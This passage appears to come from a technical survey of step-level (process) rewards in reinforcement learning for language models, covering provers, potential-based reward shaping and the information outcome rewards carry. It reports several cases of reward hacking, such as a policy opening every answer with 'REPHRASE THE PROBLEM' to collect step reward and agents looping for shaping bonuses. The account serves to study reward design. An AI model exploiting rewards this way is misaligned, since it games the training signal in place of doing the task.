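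On-policy distillation works well when a good teacher exists. Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers have reported using it or a close variant. In the Qwen3 results that Thinking Machines Lab cites, a student model started at 55.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation from the same starting point raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. This comparison somewhat overstates distillation's efficiency because it excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

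### Four hard cases

The four rewards mostly agree on the three-step example. They disagree on steps that are true but not useful, or false but useful. This table illustrates the pattern with made-up probabilities.

| Case | Chance before and after | Correctness | Chance of success | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True but useless step | 0.8, 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Restatement of the question | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
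| Wrong step | 0.8, 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Its correction | 0.4, 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| Lucky error | 0.2, 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | +0.7 |

A reward for correctness gives full credit to a step that is true but useless. Lightman and colleagues ran into a version of this problem while collecting labels. In an early phase, solutions grew one step at a time from steps that human readers had approved, and they often got stuck in endless sequences of neutral steps that were reasonable but made almost no progress. A reward for progress gives such steps no credit. It can also give a step more credit than a human reader would, because, as Setlur and colleagues point out, a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find the answer. If restating the question raises the model's chance of success, the restatement earns a positive reward.

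A step reward based on agreement with a teacher depends on the teacher's habits. If the teacher usually starts by restating the question and the student does not, a restatement earns a positive reward whether or not it helps. With a terse teacher, the same restatement would earn a negative reward.

If step rewards measure correctness, a mistake followed by its correction earns 1 in total, and if they measure the chance of success, it earns 1.2. A policy that collects the sum of its step rewards therefore gains from making a mistake and correcting it. If the rewards measure progress, the two steps cancel. Most of PRM800K has no labels for corrections, because the labelers stopped at the first mistake. In Zhang and colleagues' training data, a solution with a correct final answer counts as having no mistakes. A teacher model would probably penalize the mistake and, if it is good at spotting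 errors, favor the correction.

Suppose a solution drops a minus sign in an early step and another in a later step, so that the two errors cancel. The second error raises the chance of a correct answer, so it is rewarded by step rewards that measure chance of success or progress, which depend only on final answers. A step reward that measures correctness would not reward it, and a capable teacher would probably assign the error a low probability too.

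*PRIME* (2026) measured how rewarding such luck affects accuracy. It is a benchmark for mathematics and engineering, unrelated to the training method of the same name that derives implicit step rewards from outcomes. *PRIME* trained models with a reward that required consistent reasoning as well as a correct answer, using a large open model as the judge. Compared with rewarding the answer alone, this raised the average accuracy of Qwen3 models from 37.1% to 41.7% at 8 billion parameters and from 43.2% to 47.1% at 14 billion. The judge assessed each solution as a whole, so the experiment supports checking the reasoning but provides little evidence about scoring separate steps.

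### Why the prover should be a different policy

Setlur and colleagues add progress to the outcome reward, so that each step gets the weight

$$Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,A^\mu(s_t,a_t),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the step reward. The obvious prover is the policy itself, but it adds nothing. $Q^\pi$ and $A^\pi$ differ only by a baseline, so the expected gradient is simply $1+\alpha$ times the gradient from outcomes, which a larger learning rate would also achieve.

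The choice of prover affects the gradient only because each step is credited with only its own progress. Adding the progress of later steps would give $R-V^\mu(s_t)$, which is the outcome minus a baseline.

The prover also has to be neither too weak nor too strong. A very weak prover fails from almost any starting point, while a very strong one almost always succeeds because it can correct the policy's mistakes. In both cases, the difference between the prover's chances of success before and after a step is close to zero.

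One way to make a stronger prover is to give the policy $K$ attempts and count a success if any is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $q$, this "best-of-$K$" prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^K$. The table applies the formula to the example and to a harder problem, where the policy's chance of success is 0.02 at the start and 0.05, 0.01 and 0 after the three steps.

| Problem | Prover | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
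|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Policy itself | +0.30 | −0.60 | −0.20 |
| Example | Best of 4 | +0.06 | −0.41 | −0.59 |
| Example | Best of 32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| Harder problem | Policy itself | +0.03 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Harder problem | Best of 4 | +0.11 | −0.15 | −0.04 |
| Harder problem | Best of 32 | +0.33 | −0.53 | −0.28 |

With 32 attempts on the example, the mistake hardly matters, and the final wrong answer gets all the blame. On the harder problem, the same prover makes the difference between the good step and the mistake more than ten times as large, so a good prover for one problem can be useless for another.

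Setlur and colleagues also derive a lower bound on how much one small update improves the policy. In their bound, the improvement grows with the variance of the prover's progress scores across the policy's possible next steps, and shrinks if the prover and the policy rank those steps in opposite orders. The proof reverses a sign on the way to this result, however. Expanding the same update directly, with $\alpha=1$, gives an improvement at each state proportional to

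$$\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big]+\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^\pi(s,a),A^\mu(s,a)\big].$$

The variance here is that of the policy's own advantages. If the policy fails no matter what it writes next, both terms are zero, and no prover can raise its success rate in a single update. A prover can still help over several updates by making good early steps more common, which gives the policy more opportunities to learn how to finish from them. This fits Setlur and colleagues' explanation of their experiments, that progress rewards mainly improve exploration.

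### The experiments with provers

The cleanest test used an artificial task. The policy writes ten tokens from a vocabulary of 15 and earns a reward of 1 only if they contain a hidden sequence of five. The prover is a simple program that favors the correct next token whenever the latest tokens match the beginning of the hidden sequence. The researchers can set how strongly it favors that token. They estimated each chance of success from more than 100 rollouts, which nearly rules out measurement error as an explanation for the results.

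The policy was first trained on samples from a prover of strength 5 and started out mediocre. With progress measured under a prover of strength 10, it reached 100% accuracy within 350 iterations, while training on the outcome alone was ineffective. Only provers with strengths between about 8 and 15 helped. Outside this range, progress was close to zero in most states, as the argument about weak and strong provers predicts. After 100 iterations, the policy trained with progress rewards had also learned to produce partly correct sequences, but the policy trained on the outcome alone had not.

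The experiments with language models used Gemma 2B and 9B, small open models from Google, on MATH. Setlur and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on correct solutions. They then trained *process advantage verifiers*, which are reward models that predict progress under a given prover, and ran REINFORCE with the combined weight. Accuracy rose by 11 points for the 2B model and 15 points for the 9B model, in both cases over 7 points more than with outcome rewards alone. The models also matched the accuracy of outcome-only training with about a sixth of the training samples. (The paper's abstract gives slightly lower figures, over 6% and 5 to 6 times.)

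The best prover for both models was the fine-tuned 2B model from before reinforcement learning. It was weaker than the 9B policy from the start, and the 2B policy overtook it within a few updates. Progress rewards therefore don't train the policy to imitate the prover, since a weak prover would then hold the policy back. In a separate test that used the verifiers to guide a search for solutions, a 27B model also did better with a 9B prover than with itself as the prover.

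Training collapsed when the prover's chance of success replaced progress as the step reward. The policy learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and then rush through the solution in a single step. On one question it calculated 104,005 possible committees, when the correct number is 12,650. Restating the problem earns a high reward because a strong prover is likely to succeed afterward, even though it was just as likely to succeed before.

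In theory this shouldn't happen, because chance of success and progress, used as weights for a single step, differ only by the baseline $V^\mu(s_t)$. Setlur and colleagues attribute the collapse to noise. With a limited number of samples, the policy settled on a harmless opening that always received some reward and never found the better solutions. Subtracting the prover's chance of success before the step removes that reward from every sample, not just on average.

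The sixfold gain in sample efficiency leaves out the computation needed to build the verifier. For each policy, Setlur and colleagues collected over 300,000 partial solutions with about 20 rollouts each, or roughly 6 million continuations. The reinforcement learning run for the 2B model used 320,000 answers (10,000 iterations with a batch size of 32). Someone who trains only one model would save little or no computation, though a verifier used in many training runs could save more than it took to build. The answers were also limited to 512 tokens, a small fraction of what current reasoning models write.

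### What later work found

Later gains have been smaller. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) scored trajectories with a general-purpose language model that hadn't been trained for the purpose, and found that the scores rise as an agent progresses through a task. With the scores as a dense reward, GRPO training of Qwen3-8B on MATH was only about 1.1 times as sample-efficient as training without them. On simulated robot tasks the factor was about 1.8. The scores are a model's judgments, not changes in a prover's chance of success, so this isn't a replication. Qwen3-8B is also much stronger at mathematics than the Gemma models of 2024, so a step reward probably has less room to improve it.

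In reinforcement learning, the logarithmic progress reward of Zhang and colleagues performed about as well as checking final answers against an answer key. The reward is useful when no key exists, but it does not improve on outcome rewards when there is one.

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tested many step-reward designs on linear algebra and logical inference, including scores from a language model judge, rules that matched intermediate values, and measures based on the model's uncertainty. None gave a useful learning signal at any of three model sizes, and a plausible reward for one task did not carry over to the other. The listed designs do not include progress measured from rollouts, so the result is stronger evidence against hand-made step scores than against provers.

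Other work suggests that step scores are most useful when compared with one another. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the absolute scores of a process reward model can favor fluent solutions with wrong answers. Its method centers the scores among the incorrect solutions, which removes the general bonus for fluency but keeps the differences between their scores. The method improved accuracy on several mathematics benchmarks, and the gains depended on both the centering and giving erratic scores less weight.

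## When step rewards change the goal of training

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they at first rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point, since it earned a reward during half of each circle and received no penalty during the rest.

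Klassen reduces the problem to a few states in a row. Each move gives a reward of $-1$, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move toward the goal. One move forward and one move back then earn $-1+3-1=+1$, so an agent with no time limit does better by shuttling back and forth than by finishing. Subtracting 3 for every move away from the goal fixes this, because the round trip then earns $-2$, as it did without the bonus.

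### Potential-based shaping

Adding rewards to guide a learner is known as *reward shaping*. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved which added rewards are safe in general. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and adds to the reward for each move

$$F_t=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Any policy that is optimal with the added rewards is then optimal without them, and vice versa. In Klassen's example the potentials rise by 3 with each state on the way to the goal. Klassen also notes that shaping lowers the value of a state by $\Phi(s)$ under every policy, not just the best one, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

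*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the converse of the theorem. If a designer knows nothing about the environment or the task's own reward, only added rewards of this form are sure to preserve the optimal policies, apart from changes such as rescaling the original reward. Other bonuses can still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to show that they are.

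A bonus that the agent can collect only once can still change which policy scores highest. Suppose a trainer gives a reward of 1 for solving a problem and 0.3 for stating a certain lemma. A policy that always states the lemma and solves half the problems averages 0.8, while one that never states it and solves 70% averages 0.7. For this reason, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which used a language model to write reward functions, claims no guarantee for its own rewards. It also warns that a bonus for every step can favor longer trajectories or delay the end of the task, as the correctness marks did when a ten-step wrong answer received more reward than a three-step solution.

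The factor $\gamma$ in the formula is easy to forget, but leaving it out can reward detours. Suppose a trainer discounts at 0.95 but uses plain differences in potential as rewards. A step that raises the potential by 0.4 followed by one that lowers it again then gives a total of $0.4-0.95\times0.4=+0.02$, and the agent can repeat the detour. With the factor included, individual steps around a loop may still give a positive reward, but looping doesn't increase the total. For example, if $\gamma=0.99$, every state before the end has potential $-10$, and the end has potential 0, each step spent looping gives 0.1 and leaving gives 10. Each step of delay reduces the discounted value of leaving by as much as the looping step adds, so the discounted total is 10 however long the agent loops.

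### Why the added rewards act as a baseline

Most training of language models uses no discounting, and the argument then takes one line. Let $s_{H+1}$ be the state in which the trajectory has ended, and set its potential to zero. The rewards that shaping adds from step $t$ onward sum to

$$\sum_{t'=t}^{H}\big(\Phi(s_{t'+1})-\Phi(s_{t'})\big)=\Phi(s_{H+1})-\Phi(s_t)=-\Phi(s_t),$$

because the potentials in between cancel. What remains depends only on the state, so it is a baseline. If the trainer weights each action by its reward-to-go, shaping can change the variance of the gradient but not its expected value. Schulman and colleagues derive the same result in terms of advantages, which shaping leaves unchanged for every policy.

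The changes in the chance of success in the three-step example are potential-based rewards, with the chances 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 as the potentials. Potentials of 7, $-3$ and 40 would also leave the expected gradient unchanged, though they would make estimates of it far noisier. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this invariance when it takes potentials from a model that may misjudge how close a state is to the goal.

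Without discounting, the potential of the final state can be any constant, not just zero, but it must not depend on how the attempt went. The AppWorld rewards described earlier, which gave half of any change in the fraction of checks passed, break this condition. Their sum over a trajectory is half the final fraction minus half the initial one, so they add partial credit to the objective. If completing a task earns 1 and no check passes at the start, a policy that always passes 90% of the checks but never completes a task earns 0.45, while one that completes a quarter of the tasks and passes no checks on the rest earns 0.375 on average. Completion rates rose in those experiments, so the altered objective was evidently close enough to the intended one, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

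Sources disagree about potentials that change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites a 2012 result that the guarantee still holds for them, while *Length Value Model* (2026), which proposes a model of text length as the potential, favors freezing it because the standard guarantee assumes a fixed potential. For a policy gradient, the derivation above settles most of this disagreement. The potentials cancel within a trajectory as long as the trainer scores all its steps with the same version of $\Phi$, and the next batch can use another version. However, the trainer must not fit $\Phi$ to a batch's outcomes before scoring that batch, because the potential of $s_t$ would then carry information about what the model did after $s_t$.

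In GRPO, which gives every token the same weight, exact shaping has no effect on training. All the answers in a group start from the same prompt, so shaping lowers every total reward by the same $\Phi(s_1)$, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. A step reward that affects training through these totals must therefore break one of the theorem's conditions. *TACO* (2026), a method for training agents to use tools, computes its process reward as a difference in potential and applies it at the level of the group or trajectory, so it presents the theorem as a reason for the reward's form, not as a guarantee for the whole method.

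### Exact progress preserves the task

Progress fits this scheme almost exactly if the potential is the prover's chance of success, $V^\mu(s)$, set to zero once the answer is complete. In text generation, the current state and the step determine the next state, so the progress of every step but the last is the change in potential. The last step's progress is the outcome $R$ minus $V^\mu(s_H)$. Progress rewards are therefore the outcome reward with shaping added, and their sum from step $t$ to the end is $R-V^\mu(s_t)$.

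Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a more general version. A trainer can discard the task's own rewards altogether and use the exact advantages $A^\mu$ of any policy $\mu$ in their place. Write $J_{A^\mu}(\pi)$ for the total that a policy $\pi$ then expects to collect. By the performance difference lemma, a standard result from 2002,

$$J_{A^\mu}(\pi)=J(\pi)-J(\mu).$$

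Since $J(\mu)$ is the same for every $\pi$, the policy that collects the most advantage is also the best at the task. This holds even if $\mu$ is a poor policy. If two policies solve 60% and 40% of the problems, a prover $\mu$ that solves half of them gives total advantages of $+0.1$ and $-0.1$, and one that solves 5% gives $+0.55$ and $+0.35$, so the gap is 0.2 in both cases. The result also holds in random environments, where the advantage averages over the environment's possible responses to an action.

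### Action values can favor the wrong policy

The chance of success after a step, $Q^\mu$, does not have this property. Jia and colleagues construct a two-decision task in which it is misleading. The agent first goes to state $b$ or state $c$, with no reward. In $b$, a good finish gives a reward of 1 and a bad finish gives 0. In $c$, a good finish gives 2/3 and a bad finish gives 1/2. The best policy goes to $b$ and finishes well, for a reward of 1.

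The prover $\mu$ also goes to $b$, but finishes badly wherever it is. Under $\mu$, going to $b$ is worth 0 and going to $c$ is worth 1/2. The table lists the sum of both kinds of reward for each possible trajectory.

| Trajectory | Task reward | Sum of action values $Q^\mu$ | Sum of advantages $A^\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b$, good finish | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| $b$, bad finish | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
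| $c$, good finish | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| $c$, bad finish | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

A policy that maximizes the sum of action values goes to $c$ and finishes well. It earns 2/3 in the real task, a loss of 1/3. The trouble is double counting: the action value of going to $c$ already includes the 1/2 that the prover would earn there, and the finish then pays again. The advantage of a good finish in $c$ is only the extra 1/6, so the advantages add up to the task reward. (Here the prover itself earns nothing, so there is not even a constant to subtract.)

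Jia and colleagues conclude that the common practice of training on approximate action values is theoretically incorrect. Their proof shows that such rewards can fail, but not that they usually do. It also assumes that the trainer sums the rewards over the trajectory. If each reward instead weights only its own step, action values and advantages differ only by a baseline.

### How exact progress can speed up learning

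If progress rewards summed to the end amount to the outcome minus a baseline, it is odd that they made training about six times as sample-efficient for Setlur and colleagues. The reason is that they credit each step with only its own progress, as their objective shows:

$$J(\pi)+\alpha\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim d_t^{\pi'}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)}\big[A^\mu(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

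Here $d_t^{\pi'}$ is the distribution of states that the pre-update policy $\pi'$ reaches at step $t$. Because these states come from the old policy, the gradient of the progress term omits an action's effect on later states. The implementation is consistent with this, since its value network serves only as a baseline and learns to predict the average of $Q^\pi+\alpha A^\mu$ over the actions in the current state. A baseline for summed progress would also have to predict the progress of later steps.

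Averaged over what the model might write after step $t$, the two ways of using progress give these weights:

$$\text{summed to the end: }(1+\alpha)\,Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)-\alpha V^\mu(s_t),\qquad \text{own step only: }Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)+\alpha A^\mu(s_t,a_t).$$

When progress is summed, the prover appears only in a baseline, so the expected gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by $1+\alpha$. Exact progress can change the gradient's direction only if the trainer leaves out some of the later progress and the prover's advantages differ from the policy's own by more than a constant factor and a baseline.

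Schulman and colleagues show that generalized advantage estimation sums shaped rewards, using the value network as the potential and $\lambda$ as an extra discount factor. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the potentials no longer cancel, and they affect the expected gradient unless they equal the policy's own values. Setlur and colleagues' progress term corresponds to $\lambda=0$ with a different policy's values as the potential.

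The speed-up is compatible with the theorem only because the theorem's protection does not apply to the method. Jia and colleagues describe Setlur and colleagues as running a policy gradient on a task whose reward is the estimated advantage, and they present their own result as a guarantee for that approach. But the update Setlur and colleagues use keeps the outcome reward and does not sum the progress, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

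The task with states $b$ and $c$ makes the difference concrete. Suppose the policy has already learned to finish well in both states. Its own action values for the first decision are 1 for $b$ and 2/3 for $c$. The prover's advantages are 0 and 1/2. With progress credited to its own step, the weights are

$$b:\ 1,\qquad\qquad c:\ \tfrac{2}{3}+\tfrac{\alpha}{2},$$

and $c$ comes out ahead whenever $\alpha$ exceeds 2/3. The policy then settles on $c$ and loses 1/3, the same loss that action values caused, although every advantage is exact. Summed progress gives $1+\alpha$ for $b$ and $\tfrac{2}{3}(1+\alpha)$ for $c$, and $b$ stays ahead at any $\alpha$.

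The prover gives the move no value because it always fails from $b$, even though the policy can succeed from there. A prover is useful in the opposite case, when it can sometimes finish where the policy cannot. This suggests that the bias helps most early in training and becomes riskier once the policy performs better than the prover.

The risk did not materialize in the experiments on MATH, although the policies soon overtook their provers. Setlur and colleagues used $\alpha=5$ for the 2B model and $\alpha=3$ for the 9B model, well above the 2/3 at which the toy task goes wrong. Most values between 0.5 and 6 beat training on outcomes alone. Math problems probably have few positions from which a weaker model always fails and a stronger one always succeeds while the ranking of the alternatives is reversed, but their theory doesn't rule out such positions.

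Summed progress can also speed up learning indirectly. GRPO has no baseline that varies along the answer, and $-V^\mu(s_t)$ supplies one, which may reduce the variance. Unlike policy gradients, some methods choose actions by comparing learned action values, and these can gain even more. Klassen points out that if the potential equals the value of the best policy, the best value left to learn is zero in every state, which makes learning easy.

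### What errors do to the guarantee

No trainer has exact advantages. Jia and colleagues therefore bound the loss when a scorer $\hat r$ only approximates $A^\mu$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the scorer's root-mean-square error on its training distribution $\nu$, and let $\varepsilon_{\text{alg}}$ be how far the trained policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the highest achievable total under $\hat r$. Then

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ 2H\sqrt{C(\nu)}\;\varepsilon+\varepsilon_{\text{alg}}.$$

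The printed theorem defines $\varepsilon$ as a bound on the mean square, but the proof needs a bound on the root mean square. The coefficient $C(\nu)$ is the largest factor by which any policy can visit a state-action pair more often than $\nu$ does. It measures how far the policy can move away from the scorer's training examples during training.

With ten steps, $C=4$ and an error of 0.01, the bound allows a loss of 0.4. The bound is usually much weaker for language models, because the state is the whole text so far and two different openings never lead to the same state. Suppose the policy that wrote the scorer's training data chose each step of a ten-step solution half the time. It then wrote the whole solution once in 1,024 attempts on average, so $C$ is at least 1,024 and the bound exceeds 6, even though the loss can't exceed 1. The theorem still shows what to aim for, but it can't guarantee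 that a particular scorer will keep the loss small.

Whether errors in a model's step rewards cancel depends on how the trainer builds the reward. Suppose a model scores each step directly and rates every step 0.02 too high. Over an answer of 50 steps, the errors add up to 1, as much as a correct answer earns, so training favors longer answers. If the model instead predicts the chance of success in each state, the trainer can use that prediction as a potential and reward each step by the change in it. The errors then cancel, provided the trainer sets the final potential to zero and adds the true outcome. They don't cancel if the model's score for the finished answer replaces the true outcome, because that score then becomes the training objective.

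Setlur and colleagues' verifiers predict the chance of success, and the trainer measures a step's progress as the difference between predictions. Because each step is credited only with its own progress, later terms in the sum don't offset an error in a prediction, and $\alpha$ multiplies that error. At $\alpha=5$, a prediction that is 0.1 too high after a step raises that step's weight by 0.5, the same as if the step had raised the policy's own chance of success from 0.5 to 1.

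## How much more step rewards tell the learner

The usual argument for step rewards is that they give the learner more information than outcomes do. The argument assumes that a trajectory with step rewards has many labels instead of one, that the labels are accurate, that they concern what the trainer wants, and that the learner could not easily have inferred them from outcomes. If all four assumptions hold, training should need fewer trajectories. The size of the reduction depends mostly on how hard the labels are to infer from outcomes, and proven reductions range from a small factor to an exponential one.

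### Counting bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the outcome of one attempt gives on average

$$h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. At a success rate of 5% this is 0.29 bits. If exactly one of a solution's 16 steps is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, its location carries $\log_2 16=4$ bits, about 14 times as much.

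*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) counts information in the same way for policy gradients. Sampling several answers to a prompt produces a lot of text, but most of it is noise, and only the rewards carry useful information. Eight right-or-wrong rewards carry at most 8 bits, and about 2.3 bits when the success rate is 5%.

Suppose a grader marks each step of a 16-step solution 1 until the first mistake and 0 from then on. Only 17 patterns of marks are possible, so the marks carry at most $\log_2 17=4.09$ bits, compared with up to 16 bits for 16 independent marks. The advantage of step rewards over outcome rewards also depends on how often the model succeeds. In this table, the first mistake in a failed solution is equally likely to be at any of the 16 steps.

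| Success rate | Bits from the outcome | Bits from the outcome and the first mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 | 4.09 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 95% | 0.29 | 0.49 |

Step labels add the most when the model usually fails, because there is nearly always a mistake to find.

Labeling errors remove much of this advantage. If a grader identifies the step containing the mistake 70% of the time and otherwise names one of the other 15 at random, the 4 bits shrink to 1.95. The bit count also doesn't measure whether the rewards favor correct steps. A grader who swaps every 1 and 0 supplies as many bits as a perfect one, but a learner trained by policy gradient with those marks as rewards would learn to make mistakes.

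Bits also do not measure relevance. A grader who reports whether each step has an even number of words could supply 16 useless bits per solution. Correctness marks are relevant, but summing them changes the goal of training, as in the three-step example. In *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026), a policy that gets each of 100 steps right with probability 0.99 averages 99 correct steps but gets all 100 right in only 37% of attempts.

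### Recovering step rewards from totals

An agent can sometimes infer the step rewards from outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) studies agents that observe their states and actions but receive only the total reward for each trajectory. If that total is a sum of rewards that each depend on one state and action, every trajectory gives a linear equation in the unknown step rewards, which the agent can estimate by least squares.

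Suppose a task has two steps, A or B followed by C or D, and each choice adds a fixed reward to the total. The sequence AC earns 0.5, AD earns 0.8 and BC earns 0.3. A is therefore worth 0.2 more than B, and D is worth 0.3 more than C, so BD must earn 0.6. The totals don't determine whether A earned 0.3 and C 0.2, or each earned 0.25, but the learner doesn't need this split because both possibilities give the same total for every sequence.

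This works because the same choices recur in different combinations and their effects add up. Efroni and colleagues also warn that the number of samples plain REINFORCE needs, given the same totals, can grow exponentially with $H$ when good trajectories are hard to find.

Many step labels are computed from outcomes. *Math-Shepherd* labeled each step in its training data using eight rollouts, so labeling 16 steps this way takes 128 additional outcomes. These labels hold more information than a single outcome mainly because they summarize many more attempts. A fair comparison would give the outcome-based learner the same number of extra attempts.

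### Fixed data with good coverage

Jia and colleagues extended the idea of recovering step rewards from small tables of states to general reward models. Their learner has a fixed set of $n$ trajectories, each with its total reward, which lies between 0 and 1. It picks the step-reward model $\hat r$ from a set $\mathcal R$ of candidates whose sums best match the totals, and passes $\hat r$ to any algorithm that expects step rewards. With high probability, the error in the estimated value of a policy $\pi$ is at most of order

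$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log|\mathcal R|}{n}}.$$

Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes on the order of $C H^3 \log|\mathcal R|/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. Outcome rewards suffice "up to polynomial factors" in the sense that the extra data needed when the learner sees only total rewards grows as a power of $H$, not exponentially.

The theorem assumes that the total is a sum of step rewards and that the true step rewards are among the candidates. It also needs good coverage, meaning a small $C$, which is a coefficient like the one in the bound for inexact advantages. Suppose there are ten steps with two actions each, the state records only the step number, and the actions in the data were chosen uniformly at random. Any policy then takes a given action at a given step at most twice as often as it appears in the data, so $C$ is at most 2. Earlier analyses often required coverage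 of whole action sequences, and a particular sequence of ten actions appears on average only once in 1,024 trajectories.

It is surprising that covering the pairs is enough, because errors on individual steps can cancel in the total. The fitted model might rate one step 0.3 too high and another 0.3 too low, and a new policy might take the first step without the second. The proof uses the fact that, given the current state, the route out doesn't depend on the route in. If the data often pass through a state, they include many combinations of routes in and routes out. The model's totals can match the observed totals across these combinations only if its accumulated error is nearly the same for every route in. The model therefore predicts the total with little error for a new policy that stays among well-visited states.

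Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, found that for additive goals and data with good coverage, learning a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best from one label per trajectory takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. No method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. They compared this with a lower bound of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ for data with step rewards, and attributed the extra factor of $H$ to combining $H$ rewards into one label.

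This $H^4$ is consistent with the $H^3$ of Jia and colleagues because the rewards are scaled differently. Ren and Xie allow a reward of up to 1 per step, so a trajectory can total up to $H$. If totals run from 0 to 1 instead, their $H^4$ becomes $H^2$.

A rough calculation suggests that many of the trajectories are needed to average out noise. Their hard case is a simple chain with two actions at each step. If the label has random scatter of size $\sigma$, the learner can estimate each step's effect to within about $\sigma/\sqrt n$ from $n$ trajectories, and errors of that size at every step lower the expected return by about $H\sigma/\sqrt n$ in total. Keeping this loss below $\varepsilon$ takes about $H^2\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. The bound of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ corresponds to $\sigma\approx H$, about the largest scatter possible for a label between 0 and $H$. If the label were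 the sum of $H$ independently noisy step rewards, $\sigma$ would be about $\sqrt H$ and the count would be about $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. Seeing the step rewards separately would reduce it to about $H^2/\varepsilon^2$.

### When every step must succeed

Ren and Xie prove that a learner with fixed data may need far more trajectories, on the order of $2^H$, when the outcome is a product instead of a sum, so that a trajectory earns 1 only if every step is right. This holds even if the data cover every state-action pair well.

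A combination lock with $H$ binary digits shows why. Random attempts try both values of each digit equally often, so coverage is good, but only one attempt in $2^H$ opens the lock, and a failure reveals almost nothing. With 20 digits, each outcome gives about 0.00002 bits of information about a 20-bit code, so the learner needs about a million attempts. If the lock instead marked each digit right or wrong, one attempt would reveal the whole code. If it reported only the number of correct digits, the goal would be additive again, and 20 suitably varied attempts would give enough equations to solve for the code.

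For goals between a sum and a product, Ren and Xie define a coefficient that compares differences in step rewards with the differences they make to outcomes. In the 20-digit lock, changing one digit of the code changes that digit's reward in every attempt but changes the outcome in only one in 524,288. Learning from outcomes stays feasible if the coefficient is moderate and the goal meets some structural conditions.

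The theorem of Jia and colleagues requires an additive goal, so the lock does not contradict it, even though the lock has good coverage and nearly useless outcomes. The lock's goal becomes additive if the state also records whether every digit so far has been right, because the last step can then earn the whole reward. But random attempts almost never reach the last step with every earlier digit right, so $C$ is about $2^H$ in this case. The same difficulty appears either in the goal or in the coverage, depending on how the designer defines the state.

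### When the learner has to explore

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that collect their own data. It proves that, for additive goals, outcome rewards are enough if a single data distribution would cover every policy the learner might use. The learner needs on the order of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, multiplied by a coverage coefficient and a measure of the complexity of the candidate reward and value models. This is only about $H$ times as many as a comparable method needs with step rewards.

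Their method fits the rewards and the values together, which requires a computationally inefficient optimization. Fitting the rewards first can leave the learner stuck on a worse action. In their example, the first step always earns 0.20, and the second earns 0.20 for action 1 and 0.19 for action 2. A wrong model assigns 0 to the first step, and 0.38 and 0.39 to the two actions. It correctly predicts a total of 0.39 after action 2, so a learner that adopts it and sees only totals keeps choosing action 2 and never sees the total of 0.40 that would refute the model. Observing the first step's reward once would refute it, because the model predicts 0 instead of 0.20.

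Without coverage, the gap can be exponential even with two steps. Chen and colleagues hide a direction $v$ among many candidates in $d$-dimensional space. The learner picks a candidate $a$ and receives two rewards, which depend on how closely $a$ aligns with $v$:

$$r_1=\tfrac13\big[1+a\cdot v+\max(0,\,a\cdot v-\tfrac23)\big],\qquad r_2=\tfrac13\big[1-a\cdot v\big].$$

The second reward falls steadily as $a$ gets closer to $v$, so a learner that sees it can estimate $v$ from on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. In the total reward, the two $a\cdot v$ terms cancel and leave $\tfrac23+\tfrac13\max(0,\,a\cdot v-\tfrac23)$. Every wrong candidate has $a\cdot v\le\tfrac23$, so it earns $\tfrac23on average, while the right one earns $\tfrac79$. A learner that sees only outcomes therefore has to try the candidates one by one, and their number grows exponentially with $d$. The construction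 allows about 640 million candidates at $d=100$.

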